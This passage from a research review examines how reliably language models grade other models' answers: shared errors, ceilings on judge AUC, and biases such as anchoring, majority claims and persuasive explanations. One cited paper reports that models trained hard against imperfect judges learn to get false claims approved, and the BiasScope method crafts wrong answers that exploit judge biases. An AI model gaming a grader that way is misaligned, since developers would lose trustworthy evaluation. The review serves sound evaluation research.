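| Research maths, 5 options | Sonnet | 26.7% | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual questions, free text | Sonnet | 56.7% | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual questions, free text | Haiku | 63.3% | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| GPQA-Diamond, 4 options | Sonnet | 62.6% | 0.751 | 0.735 |
| GPQA-Diamond, 4 options | Haiku | 54.0% | 0.694 | 0.794 |

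The predicted AUC is an upper limit, since noise and shared errors can only lower the measured AUC. Four of the five results stay below it. The exception is Haiku on GPQA-Diamond. Chen and colleagues suggest that this AUC is too high because it isn't corrected for difficulty, or that reading the agent's reasoning may have helped Haiku solve questions it couldn't solve alone. Both explanations are plausible, but they also make the upper limit hard to refute.

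On factual questions, Haiku's AUC of 0.634 almost equals its accuracy of 0.633. The formula gives equal values if all of a judge's errors match the errors it is grading. The agent was also Haiku, so the judge may well have shared its mistakes. However, noisy scoring could produce the same AUC, and Chen and colleagues do not make this comparison themselves.

Four judges from other developers took the same test. On the maths questions, they solved 8% to 21% and had AUCs of 0.31 to 0.57. On the factual questions, they solved 33% to 80% and had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.80. The clearest case was DeepSeek's V4-flash, which solved 73% of GPQA-Diamond with an AUC of 0.76, but solved 8% of the maths with an AUC of 0.31. On factual questions, two small judges had AUCs of 0.75 and 0.77, above the ceiling of about 0.67 set by their accuracy. These figures are not corrected for difficulty. In the main analysis,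 that correction was 0.12 to 0.19 on factual questions, which would bring both judges back under the ceiling.

### Why a benchmark score overstates what a judge can do

A judge's published benchmark accuracy can overstate c, because models tend to run out of room on questions they can't solve, and the conventional figure leaves unfinished questions out. Sonnet's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 84.0% on the questions it answered within the length limit, but 62.6% with unfinished questions counted as unsolved, so it must have failed to finish about a quarter of the questions.

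Chen and colleagues then gave Sonnet similar questions from a newer and larger set that it was less likely to have seen, and its accuracy fell to 54.7%. Contamination may explain this further drop of 7.9 points, or the newer questions may just have been harder. The treatment of unfinished answers made a much larger difference, 21.4 points. As a cross-check, they inverted the AUC formula to estimate c from Sonnet's grading alone, and got 60.2%. The same check failed for Haiku, where the two estimates were 35.3% and 69.1%.

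With four options, the highest possible AUC is 0.89 at 84.0% accuracy and 0.70 at 54.7% accuracy, a difference large enough to change a decision about a judge.

### Letting the judge decide

In a small final experiment, the judge's scores did determine which rewrites the program kept. The researchers compared this with using the answer key and with accepting rewrites at random. The AUCs below come from answers collected beforehand.

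| Task | Who decides | Final score | Harmful rewrites accepted | Good rewrites rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Answer key | 0.908 | 0% | 0% |
| Factual | Judge with AUC 0.735 | 0.825 | 0% | 44% |
| Factual | Judge with AUC 0.620 | 0.842 | 33% | 33% |
| Factual | Random choice | 0.875 | 33% | 50% |
| Maths | Answer key | 0.363 | 0% | 0% |
| Maths | Judge with AUC 0.425 | 0.238 | 50% | 50% |
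| Maths | Random choice | 0.350 | 25% | 25% |

The judge with the highest AUC accepted no harmful rewrites, but it rejected so many good ones that the agent finished no better than with random choice. That agent also finished slightly behind the one with the weaker judge. On maths, where the judge's AUC was below 0.5, the agent did worse than with random choice in both runs. With only two or three runs per condition, the experiment gives some evidence that AUC predicts which kind of mistake a judge will make, but no evidence that a higher AUC leads to a better agent.

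### When checking is easier than solving

Chen and colleagues restrict their model to questions that have a single answer and that the judge grades without a rubric (a list of grading criteria) or outside evidence. They accept that a judge can sometimes catch an error without solving the whole problem, for example by noticing that the units are wrong or that one step of a proof fails.

A judge can grade some trap items without being able to solve them. To reject 10 cents for the ball, it only has to add up the two prices. To reject day 24 for the lily pads, it only has to notice that if they covered half the lake that day, they would cover all of it on day 25. The lure calculation therefore underestimates a judge that checks the answer. It may be more accurate for semantic illusions, because a judge that hasn't noticed the false assumption has no sum to check.

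*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that easy, dependable checks exist today only in formal domains, where a program can verify a proof, run code or apply the rules of a game. Everywhere else, developers rely on human raters, LLM judges or similar substitutes, and a model trained hard enough against any of these learns to get false claims approved. In the paper's simulation of picking the best of 4,096 answers, a checker whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality achieved half the improvement of a perfect one. Most developers who need an LLM judge work outside the formal domains, so easy checks will often be unavailable where they would be useful.

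### Misjudging problems the model can solve

In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models as both solvers and judges. As judges, the models saw two answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the better one. The questions came from MATH (maths problems), GPQA (the larger set that includes GPQA-Diamond) and MMLU-Pro (a broad knowledge test).

Models that solved more problems were also better judges on average. But each model misjudged many of the problems it had solved, a failure called the solve-to-judge gap. The gap ranged from 13.9% of solved problems for the best model to 37.3% for the worst. Random guessing would misjudge 50%.

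In one example, the point (4, 7) is on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on the graph of y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, solved this correctly. As a judge, it then preferred an answer that halved the 4 to get (2, 2) and a sum of 4, and criticised the other answer for using (8, 2), the point it had found itself.

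Part of the gap is probably due to lucky guesses, which count as solved problems. Qwen2.5-7B answered 32% of GPQA's four-option questions correctly. If it guessed whenever it didn't know, it knew about 9% of the answers and guessed another 23% correctly. Its 44.5% gap on GPQA is therefore weak evidence that it failed to use something it knew. Lucky guesses are much rarer on MATH, where its gap was still 33.7%. Stronger reasoning models had much smaller gaps on MATH, as low as 4.7%.

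The published figures can also be used to calculate how often a model judged correctly on problems it had *not* solved. A judge that only compares answers with its own could do no better than a coin toss on these, because its own wrong answer can never match the right candidate. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, with the figures for unsolved problems calculated from each model's overall accuracy and its gap.

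| | MATH: solved | MATH: unsolved | GPQA: solved | GPQA: unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 68% | 56% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 75% | 68% | 63% | 51% |
| Qwen 32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 93% | 94% | 76% | 42% |

On GPQA, the models judged unsolved problems at about chance level or worse, as the hidden-solver model predicts. On MATH, they did much better, and having solved a problem made little or no difference to how well they judged it. One explanation is that a written maths solution has steps that a judge can check, while a claim about graduate chemistry often doesn't. Another is that the models solved some of these problems on a second try while judging. The 94% is also based on only about 45 problems.

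Knowing the answer helps a judge a great deal. When Sun and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt, Qwen2.5-32B's judging accuracy across the three tests rose from 66.7% to 94.5%. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.6%, so even with the correct answer it picked the wrong response about one time in six.

Practice at solving problems did not narrow the gap by itself. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to write its own solution before each verdict. Its gap widened from 37.3% to 44.5% when they rewarded only correct solutions, but fell to 21.1% when they also rewarded correct verdicts.

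A judge may also find an error and fail to act on it. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares AI judges with experts who mark students' maths, and in two of its worked examples the judge names the student's main mistake but still gives too high a mark. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites work by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala in which judges without a reference answer tended to give wrong answers too much credit. A judge that strictly compared each answer with its own would be too harsh overall. With c = 0.7 and four options, it would reject 30% of right answers and approve only 10% of wrong ones. Real judges seem to be more lenient, or to share more of the errors they grade.

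### Do different models make different mistakes?

Developers often try to avoid shared errors by using a judge from another company, or several judges that vote. Both methods work best when different models make different mistakes, but the evidence suggests that models often make the same ones.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, where each question has four options, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

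These figures give a rough estimate of ρ for ordinary questions. If 60% of a judge's errors match the candidate's and c = 0.7, then ρ = 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and the AUC is 0.76, between the 0.80 for evenly spread errors and the 0.70 for a universal lure. The true AUC is probably lower, since a question the candidate gets wrong is likely to be hard for the judge as well.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others, which made that model the kind of judge that Chen and colleagues describe. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A leaderboard that relied on such a judge would understate the differences in accuracy between models.

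Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much shared errors weaken a vote. Their ten judges were five small open models, each with two different prompts. They recorded which verdicts each judge got wrong and found an average correlation of 0.206 between the errors of any two judges. For n judges with an average correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent judges is

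n/(1 + (n − 1)r) = 10/(1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5.

This number measures how precisely the panel can estimate an average, such as how often one system beats another. It does not mean that three or four of the judges would vote as accurately as all ten. But ignoring the correlation can lead to false confidence. In simulated comparisons on 100 pairs of answers, a test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent sometimes found a significant difference when a test that counted each pair once did not. This happened in 28% of the comparisons in one category of questions, but in at most 2% of those on maths.

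More capable judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the same formula, the three together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly more often than a single judge. Adding weaker models made the panel's errors more independent but did not make it more accurate. A mixed panel of 11 judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent ones, and its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time.

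Errors in the answer key could account for some of that 0.56. When a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong, and three judges whose true errors are independent each disagree with the key 8% of the time. Their apparent errors would then correlate at about 0.32. Hossain and colleagues checked the effect of wrong labels and found it small, but they report this for the ten weaker judges, whose many real errors would mask the effect.

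A rubric doesn't remove the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested several judges with the same written criteria on nine sets of human-graded work. One judge, Jev, returns only a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no reasoning. On the verdicts where Jev was most confident and wrong, three LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. Some of these shared errors may be differences of convention, since the judges all gave lower marks than the human raters on most of the sets with graded scales. Still, passing Jev's least confident verdicts to one of these LLM judges improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

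## Do models that reason well still show biases when they grade?

Models that reason well still show biases when they grade, although reasoning often helps. Judges that reason before they answer are usually more accurate than similar models that don't, and they change their verdicts less often when something irrelevant in the prompt changes. But many of them have changed their verdicts after seeing a claim about what most people think, an earlier score or a plausible argument. The newest judges hardly favour an answer for its position and mostly ignore claims about what most people think, but they still react to an answer's tone and to invented citations.

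### Counting changed verdicts

To measure a bias in grading, a tester gives the judge a question and two answers, one better than the other, and records the verdict. The tester then changes one thing that should not matter and asks again. The tester might swap the two answers, pad one of them, attach an invented citation, or show the judge an earlier score.

Suppose the question is whether 3.8 or 3.11 is larger. Answer A is 3.8, answer B is 3.11, and the judge correctly picks A. The tester then adds the sentence "90% of people believe that B is better". If the judge now picks B, the claim about the majority has changed the judge's verdict.

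The share of verdicts that stay the same is the robustness rate. On its own it can mislead, because a model may also change its verdict when it gets exactly the same prompt twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore send the original prompt a second time and subtract:

excess = share unchanged on repetition − share unchanged with the added cue.

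If a judge repeats 96 of 100 verdicts on the same prompt but only 84 after the majority claim, the excess is 12 changed verdicts per 100. A judge that repeats 85 and then 84 has an excess of 1. The second judge is unreliable because it changes 15 verdicts even on the same prompt, but the majority claim hardly affects it.

Which answer gets the cue also matters. A judge that marks down invented citations will look more accurate if the citation is always on the worse answer. Lukassen and colleagues saw this in decision models, judges like Jev that return a probability and write no reasoning. An invented citation on the worse answer raised the typical decision model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, while one on the better answer lowered it to 41%.

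### The first two batteries

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced a set of bias tests called CoBBLEr in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. They had 16 models answer 50 questions and then compare the answers in pairs, each pair in both orders. They checked whether a judge's choice depended on an answer's position, its length, the name of the model that wrote it, or whether the judge had written it. They also added false claims that most people preferred one answer, and irrelevant facts, such as that one system likes oranges and apples.

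About 40% of the comparisons showed signs of bias, but this figure should be compared with the rate expected from an unbiased judge. A judge choosing at random would pick whichever answer came first in both orders 25% of the time, and Koo and colleagues expect an unbiased judge to side with the majority claim at about the same rate. Some apparent bias may also be good judgement because, as the researchers acknowledge, GPT-4 would often be right to prefer its own answer to one from a much weaker model.

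A year later, *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended the list to 12 biases and tested six models with a battery called CALM. Another model made the changes to the answers, for example by adding padding or an emotional tone. Some tests used 439 questions from preference data, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and others used 500 maths and science questions. The stronger models did well overall but still showed significant biases on some tests.

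Lukassen and colleagues reran nine of the 12 tests in October 2026 and included two of CALM's original judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. They also found that CALM's data always put the better answer first, which would make a judge that favours the first answer look accurate, so they shuffled the order.

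### Two studies of reasoning, two conclusions

Two studies from 2025 asked whether reasoning models make less biased judges, and they seem to disagree. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) concludes that reasoning models remain vulnerable to majority claims on preference data, where they are no more robust than ordinary models, but do better on factual questions. The paper compares DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3, and Llama 3.3 70B with a version trained on R1's outputs. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same when a cue supported a wrong answer, averaged from the paper's results for each dataset.

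| | Majority claim, preference data | Majority claim, maths and chemistry | False authority, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 75% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 82% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61% | 60% | 55% |
| Llama 70B trained on R1's outputs | 67% | 48% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 50% | 70% |

(The second column leaves out history and psychology because the paper gives each reasoning model identical figures for the two subjects, which may be a copying error.)

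These averages only partly support the conclusion. On preference data, both reasoning models were less affected by the majority claim than their non-reasoning counterparts, but they were still far from immune. On one dataset, R1's accuracy fell from 73% to 37%, well below chance, while GPT-4o, which does not use long reasoning, was much more robust. On factual questions, R1 did clearly better than V3, but the reasoning version of Llama did worse than the original, so the claimed advantage depends mainly on R1.

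R1 had an advantage on the factual questions, which were multiple-choice with ten options, so the "judge" was solving a problem. In the majority test, R1 got 92% of the maths questions right before the researchers added the claim about the majority's answer, while V3 got 56%. A model that can work out the answer has a good reason to ignore the majority. A judge can't work out the answer to a preference question in the same way, and a claim that 90% of people prefer an answer is some evidence about which answer people prefer.

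Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They tested three small Qwen 3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with reasoning on and off, which is a cleaner comparison than one between two separately trained models. Their questions came from RewardBench, a set of answer pairs on chat, safety and reasoning tasks.

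Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 79% to 90%. Most of the gain was on the reasoning tasks (77% to 96%) and the difficult chat questions (60% to 79%). On safety, the model scored 95% with a written rubric and no reasoning, but 88% with reasoning and no rubric. The smallest model scored below 50% on difficult chat and safety even with reasoning, so reasoning can't make up for a model that is too weak for the task.

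The researchers tested for bias only on the largest of the three. The table shows how often its verdict stayed the same.

| Change to the prompt | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Majority claim | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Irrelevant story about one assistant | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Longer wrong answer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Some of this improvement probably comes from the model becoming more stable in general, not from resisting any particular bias. The majority claim changed verdicts only 2.6 points more often than the irrelevant story with reasoning off, and 2.0 points more often with reasoning on. The story is an imperfect baseline because it may have influenced the judge too, but Jayarao and colleagues do not report how often the model changed its verdict on an identical prompt.

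The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both, reasoning usually helped most when the judge could check the answer. With reasoning on, Qwen's consistency under the majority claim rose by 11 points on reasoning tasks but by only about one on ordinary chat. The measures also differ. Wang and colleagues always attributed the wrong answer to the majority, while Jayarao and colleagues' template could attribute either one. A majority claim that supports the judge's existing verdict gives the judge no reason to change it, so Jayarao and colleagues' method should produce higher consistency.

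Wang and colleagues also report a preference for the later answer that looks specific to reasoning models, although DeepSeek's V3, which is not a reasoning model, showed it more strongly than R1. Averaged over the preference data, V3 was right 89% of the time when the better answer came second and 55% when it came first, compared with 81% and 70% for R1. Inserting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers made the DeepSeek models choose the second more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned this preference from training text in which a conclusion follows deliberation. The bias may come from something in DeepSeek's training data that V3 and R1 share.

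### The judges of 2026

Lukassen and colleagues also tested five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They counted a bias only if the share of prompts a judge reacted to wrongly was clearly more than 5 in 100 above chance. By that rule, none of the five had a position bias or followed the majority. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100.

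The five judges still reacted to an emotional tone and to invented citations about as strongly as the 2024 judges did. All five also marked down a good answer when the researchers padded it, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had preferred padded answers. Averaged over the tests, each judge reacted wrongly to between 8.6 and 11.3 more prompts in 100 than expected by chance, about the same as GPT-4o's 8.7 or worse.

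Some of these reactions are reasonable. A padded answer may really be worse, and a judge that spots a fake citation has reason to be suspicious. The emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear. The researchers did not have people grade the same rewritten answers, so they can't separate these explanations.

This study doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either, but one comparison suggests that reasoning may reduce bias. Qwen3.8-27B, which wrote a short explanation before its verdict, changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance after a majority claim. Two decision models built on it, which write no explanation, changed 26 and 27. The difference could come from the missing explanation, the extra training that turned Qwen into a decision model, or the different format of the request.

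### Showing the judge an earlier score

Developers often ask a judge to grade a revised answer, and the prompt may still contain the score from the previous round. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested how that earlier score affects the new one in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They wrote 20 tasks, generated one decent answer to each, and had eight judges score the same answers from 0 to 5. In the anchored version, the prompt described the answer as a revision and included an attempt number and a random earlier score below the pass mark of 4.

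Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. The average also fell by 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, but barely changed for Llama 3.1 8B. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points, even though the answers were identical.

Whether the number itself was the anchor is less clear. In classic anchoring, an earlier score of 1 should lower the judge's grade more than an earlier score of 3.9. But when Kapetanovic and colleagues varied the earlier score for GPT-4.1 on one creative-writing answer, it made almost no difference how high the score was. The average grade was 5.00 with no extra information, 4.80 when the prompt said only that the answer was a revision, and 4.36 when it included an earlier score. The judge may have responded mainly to being told that the answer had failed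 before. On a summary they tested separately, however, a higher earlier score did lead to a higher grade.

A judge could reasonably treat a real earlier score as evidence. These scores were random, but the prompt didn't say so. If a judge relies on an earlier score, its own verdict is no longer an independent check on that score.

A wrong label can influence a model that is checking it. In an experiment with real data, GPT-4.1 rechecked 441 marketing messages that another model had already classified and that people had labelled correctly. Of the 222 messages the first model had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% when it did not see the earlier label and 11.3% when it did. For the other 219, GPT-4.1 was shown a false label. It had classified 167 of these correctly without the label, but changed 17 of them (10.2%) to the false label after seeing it.

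Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help. For the summary, it increased the drop in GPT-4.1's score from 0.43 to 0.63. On the messages, 13.4% of correct verdicts changed to the false label, though the samples were too small to show whether this was worse than without the instruction. A warning to ignore the earlier verdict cut that figure to 4.3% but did not improve the summary's score. Removing the earlier verdict from the prompt is safer when the judge doesn't need it.

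### A plausible case for a wrong answer

AI judges often receive an explanation along with the answer they grade. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the explanation alone. They gave 14 judges 180 questions about images, such as charts and medical scans, each with one proposed answer and no reference answer. They showed the judges each proposed answer both with and without a supporting explanation.

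On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when they came without an explanation, 29.7% when they came with an ordinary justification written after the fact, and 28.6% when they came with a chain of thought. Arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques misled the judges no more than the ordinary justifications did, so an explanation didn't have to be manipulative to mislead them. After calling an answer "definitely incorrect", judges still accepted it 36% to 39% of the time when it came with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when the explanation was generic and offered no support for the answer.

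The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, which suggests that they had become more lenient and not worse at telling right from wrong. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let W be the share of wrong answers a judge rejects and R the share of right answers it rejects. Then

d′ = z(W) − z(R) and c = ½[z(W) + z(R)],

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the judge separates right from wrong answers better. A lower c means it accepts answers more readily. The average rates give

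no explanation: d′ = −0.19 + 0.73 = 0.54 and c = ½(−0.19 − 0.73) = −0.46

chain of thought: d′ = −0.57 + 1.19 = 0.62 and c = ½(−0.57 − 1.19) = −0.88.

So c fell sharply while d′ hardly changed. Cai and colleagues also did the calculation for each judge separately and found the same pattern, with no clear average change in d′.

If every system attaches explanations of similar quality, a more lenient judge may still rank the systems correctly, but it will overstate how often they are right. The judges' overall accuracy can hide this leniency. In this experiment it fell by less than two percentage points, because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

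Explanations could still mislead stronger judges, but the effect was smaller in most of the commercial models than in the open ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected more wrong answers when it saw explanations, by 2 to 6 percentage points, and so did GPT-5.6 Luna, by 6 to 11, though Luna became more lenient on a second dataset. Persuasive arguments also led judges to accept wrong answers to easy questions that they could answer correctly themselves. Telling the judges to solve the question first helped only a little, and inconsistently. All the questions depended on images, so the effect may differ when the judge can check everything in the text.

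### Searching for biases nobody has listed

CoBBLEr and CALM can find only the biases their designers thought of. *BiasScope*, by Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), attempts to find new ones automatically. One model rewrites wrong answers to make them more appealing, a judge compares them with the right answers, and the first model looks for patterns in the judge's mistakes. It then writes new wrong answers that exploit each suspected bias. If the judge's error rate rises on a separate test, JudgeBench, the method adds that bias to its list. One bias it found was overvaluing new or unusual information.

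The method found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small models, and the rewritten answers raised the models' error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points. Maths started with the lowest error rate and had the largest rise, 11.1 points. The number of biases is less informative, because any increase in errors was enough to confirm one. The model with 48 biases was already wrong 48.6% of the time on the original test, so some of them may be noise.

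Lai and colleagues used ten of the biases to build a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro, with 1,178 pairs of answers. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the best of the five models tested, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6. On average, the five models' error rate was 25.9 percentage points higher than on the original JudgeBench.

Developers can't use these rates to estimate how often a judge will fail in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately selected difficult cases. They began with 6,200 rewritten pairs and kept only those that another capable model, Qwen3-32B, got wrong in both orders. They then removed pairs in which both answers led to the same result. The test is useful for comparing judges on difficult cases, but it may be especially hard for models that share Qwen's weaknesses.

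### Which grading biases could a vignette reveal?

The vignettes psychologists use have counterparts to some of these biases but not others.

| Bias in grading | Closest bias in a vignette |
|---|---|
| Moving towards an earlier score | Anchoring |
| Siding with a claimed majority | Conformity |
| Reacting to an emotional tone | Framing, loosely |
| Preferring an answer for its position | None |
| Preferring an answer for its length | None |
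| Preferring one's own answers, or those of related models | None |

For the first two, a vignette at least tests something similar. An irrelevant number shifted models' estimates in vignettes, and an earlier score shifted most judges' grades. But the number in a marketing vignette is supposed to be irrelevant, while an earlier score looks like somebody's opinion of the answer being graded, so a model could ignore the number and still be swayed by the score.

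A vignette can't test whether a judge favours the first answer, the longer answer or its own work, because it leaves out what triggers these biases. It asks for a decision about a scenario and doesn't present two finished answers to compare. A multiple-choice battery can reveal a preference for the first option in a list, as one did for opinion questions, but choosing between short options differs from comparing two full answers.

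A developer has to look for these biases in the judge's actual verdicts. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a way to do this and correct the results. The method treats each bias as misplaced confidence about a particular group of answers. For example, a judge that favours its own model family will be too confident that answers from that family are better. The method adjusts the judge's confidence across many groups at once, including groups nobody specified in advance. The researchers report that this also made the judge better at predicting which answer people would prefer.

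## Do trap-test scores predict how accurately a model grades?

A brief search found no studies that compare models' CRT or bias-vignette scores with their grading accuracy, though it may have missed one. The nearest evidence is that scores on broad sets of ordinary tasks predict grading accuracy fairly well. Trap-test scores might predict it too, because capable models tend to do well at both trap tests and grading.

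### What a direct test would need

A direct test would give a trap battery to a few dozen models, have them grade answers already known to be right or wrong, and compare the two sets of scores. This would measure the battery's predictive validity, one of seven kinds of validity listed in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a critique of AI judges. The battery's items would have to be new, and each model would need the same settings for both tasks, since switching reasoning on or off can change both scores.

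The test also needs a third score for each model, its general ability. Let a be the correlation between trap scores and grading accuracy, b the correlation between trap scores and general ability, and c the correlation between grading accuracy and general ability. The correlation between trap scores and grading accuracy among models of equal ability, called the partial correlation, is

(a − bc) / √[(1 − b²)(1 − c²)].

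Suppose trap scores correlate strongly with grading accuracy, at 0.80, and both correlate with general ability at 0.90. The partial correlation between trap scores and grading accuracy, controlling for general ability, is then (0.80 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81) = −0.05. Trap scores would therefore add almost nothing to a prediction of grading accuracy based on general ability.

If general ability drives both scores, a model that does well on the traps will still usually grade well, so trap scores could forecast grading accuracy even without a control for ability. But a general ability score would forecast it too, and developers already publish many of those. The trap-based forecast would also fail if training on trap items raised a model's trap score without making it more capable. The claim that trap tests detect a habit of checking, which a judge then uses, still needs a control for ability.

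A study needs about 30 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5 at the 5% significance level, and about 86 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.3. Related models, such as several versions of one model, count for less because their results are not independent.

A similar comparison is possible within a single model. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) records whether the judge answered each question correctly, whether its verdict on another answer was correct, and whether that answer was itself correct. It then computes the partial correlation between the first two, holding the third constant. Without that control, a judge that approves everything could appear to use its own solutions. It would solve more of the easy questions, and it would also give more correct verdicts on them because most answers to easy questions are right. A study could apply the same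 method to trap questions.

### What general leaderboards predict

The closest evidence comes from *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026), which compared 14 decision models with four ordinary LLM judges. Decision models return probabilities and write no reasoning. The paper calls them System-1 models, after the psychologists' term for fast, intuitive thinking.

The Jev Decision Index, a public leaderboard that ranks decision models on general tasks, covers 53 datasets, none of which involves judging. Subramanian compared the models' index scores with their average accuracy on three judge benchmarks, which are sets of answers with known correct verdicts. JudgeBench mainly tests whether a judge can pick the correct answer from two, and LLMBar whether it can pick the one that follows the instructions. In RewardBench 2, the judge picks the best of four answers.

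Across 12 models, the correlation was 0.96. Three of the 12 were versions of a model called Kev, and the index had scored later revisions of Kev than Subramanian tested. The correlation across the other nine models was 0.89. The smallest Kev also graded far worse than any other model, at 45%, and one extreme case can raise a correlation considerably.

The table shows the nine models and the one Kev model that took all the tests. The last column gives their accuracy on EvalBiasBench, a set of 80 hand-written answer pairs that tests for six grading biases.

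| | Decision Index | Average judging accuracy | EvalBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| pplx-decider 1.2 | 68.0 | 81.5% | 90.0% |
| DReX-Max | 66.6 | 86.3% | 92.5% |
| Jev 1.14 | 60.2 | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| Span-02 | 59.1 | 77.8% | 91.2% |
| Clef | 54.9 | 71.2% | 60.0% |
| pplx-flash 1.2 | 54.3 | 69.8% | 80.0% |
| DReX v2.0 | 52.8 | 75.1% | 87.5% |
| DReX v1.5 | 45.8 | 69.6% | 73.8% |
| Clef-flash | 44.4 | 66.2% | 71.2% |
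| Kev-4B | 34.9 | 65.2% | 67.5% |

Nine models can't pin down a correlation very precisely. The usual method converts r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and converts back:

½ ln[(1 + 0.89)/(1 − 0.89)] = 1.42, with standard error 1/√(9 − 3) = 0.41.

The range 1.42 ± 0.80 converts back to a 95% interval of about 0.55 to 0.98 for the correlation. This interval is probably too narrow, because the nine models come from only five developers. On a second leaderboard, S1MB, the correlation was 0.95 across nine models. Excluding Kev left six models and a correlation of 0.78, with a 95% interval of −0.09 to 0.97.

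The index is still useful for making a shortlist, as Subramanian recommends, but less useful for choosing between the best models. The model with the highest index score, pplx-decider, graded less accurately than the next two. Predictions from a straight line fitted to the nine models typically miss a model's judging accuracy by 3 or 4 percentage points. The index also doesn't measure specific weaknesses. On the full RM-Bench, another set of answer pairs, pplx-decider was 17 points less accurate when the more elaborate answer was the worse one than when it was the better one, while the difference for Jev was only 9 points.

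These results don't validate a trap battery. The index measures ability broadly, so the result mainly supports the rival explanation that able models are good at most things, including grading. The index and the judging tests also used much the same multiple-choice format. Subramanian adds that some of the models may share training sources with the leaderboards. The correlations cover only models that answer without reasoning, and it's unclear whether they would hold for judges that write out a chain of thought, which trap tests are supposed to encourage.

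The table also allows a rough version of the missing analysis, with EvalBiasBench in place of a trap battery. Across the ten models, EvalBiasBench scores correlate with judging accuracy at 0.81. With the Decision Index held constant, the correlation falls to 0.56, with a 95% interval of −0.16 to 0.89. This isn't a good test of trap batteries, since EvalBiasBench is itself a judging test and so is more likely to predict judging accuracy than the bat-and-ball problem is. Even so, with only ten models, the adjusted correlation can't be clearly distinguished from zero.

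The bias scores also depend on the test's format. Clef scored 60% when it chose between two answers, but 84% when it checked each answer separately against a list of yes-or-no questions.

### Which grading accuracy?

Trap-test scores might predict accuracy on one kind of grading but not another. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested judges on four datasets. In LLMBar, one answer in each pair is objectively better, while PandaLM and Chatbot Arena record which answer people preferred. In the fourth, taken from the Judge's Verdict benchmark, the judge gives a single answer one of three marks. The table compares a small and a large model from the same family, then lists the best judge on each dataset.

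| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
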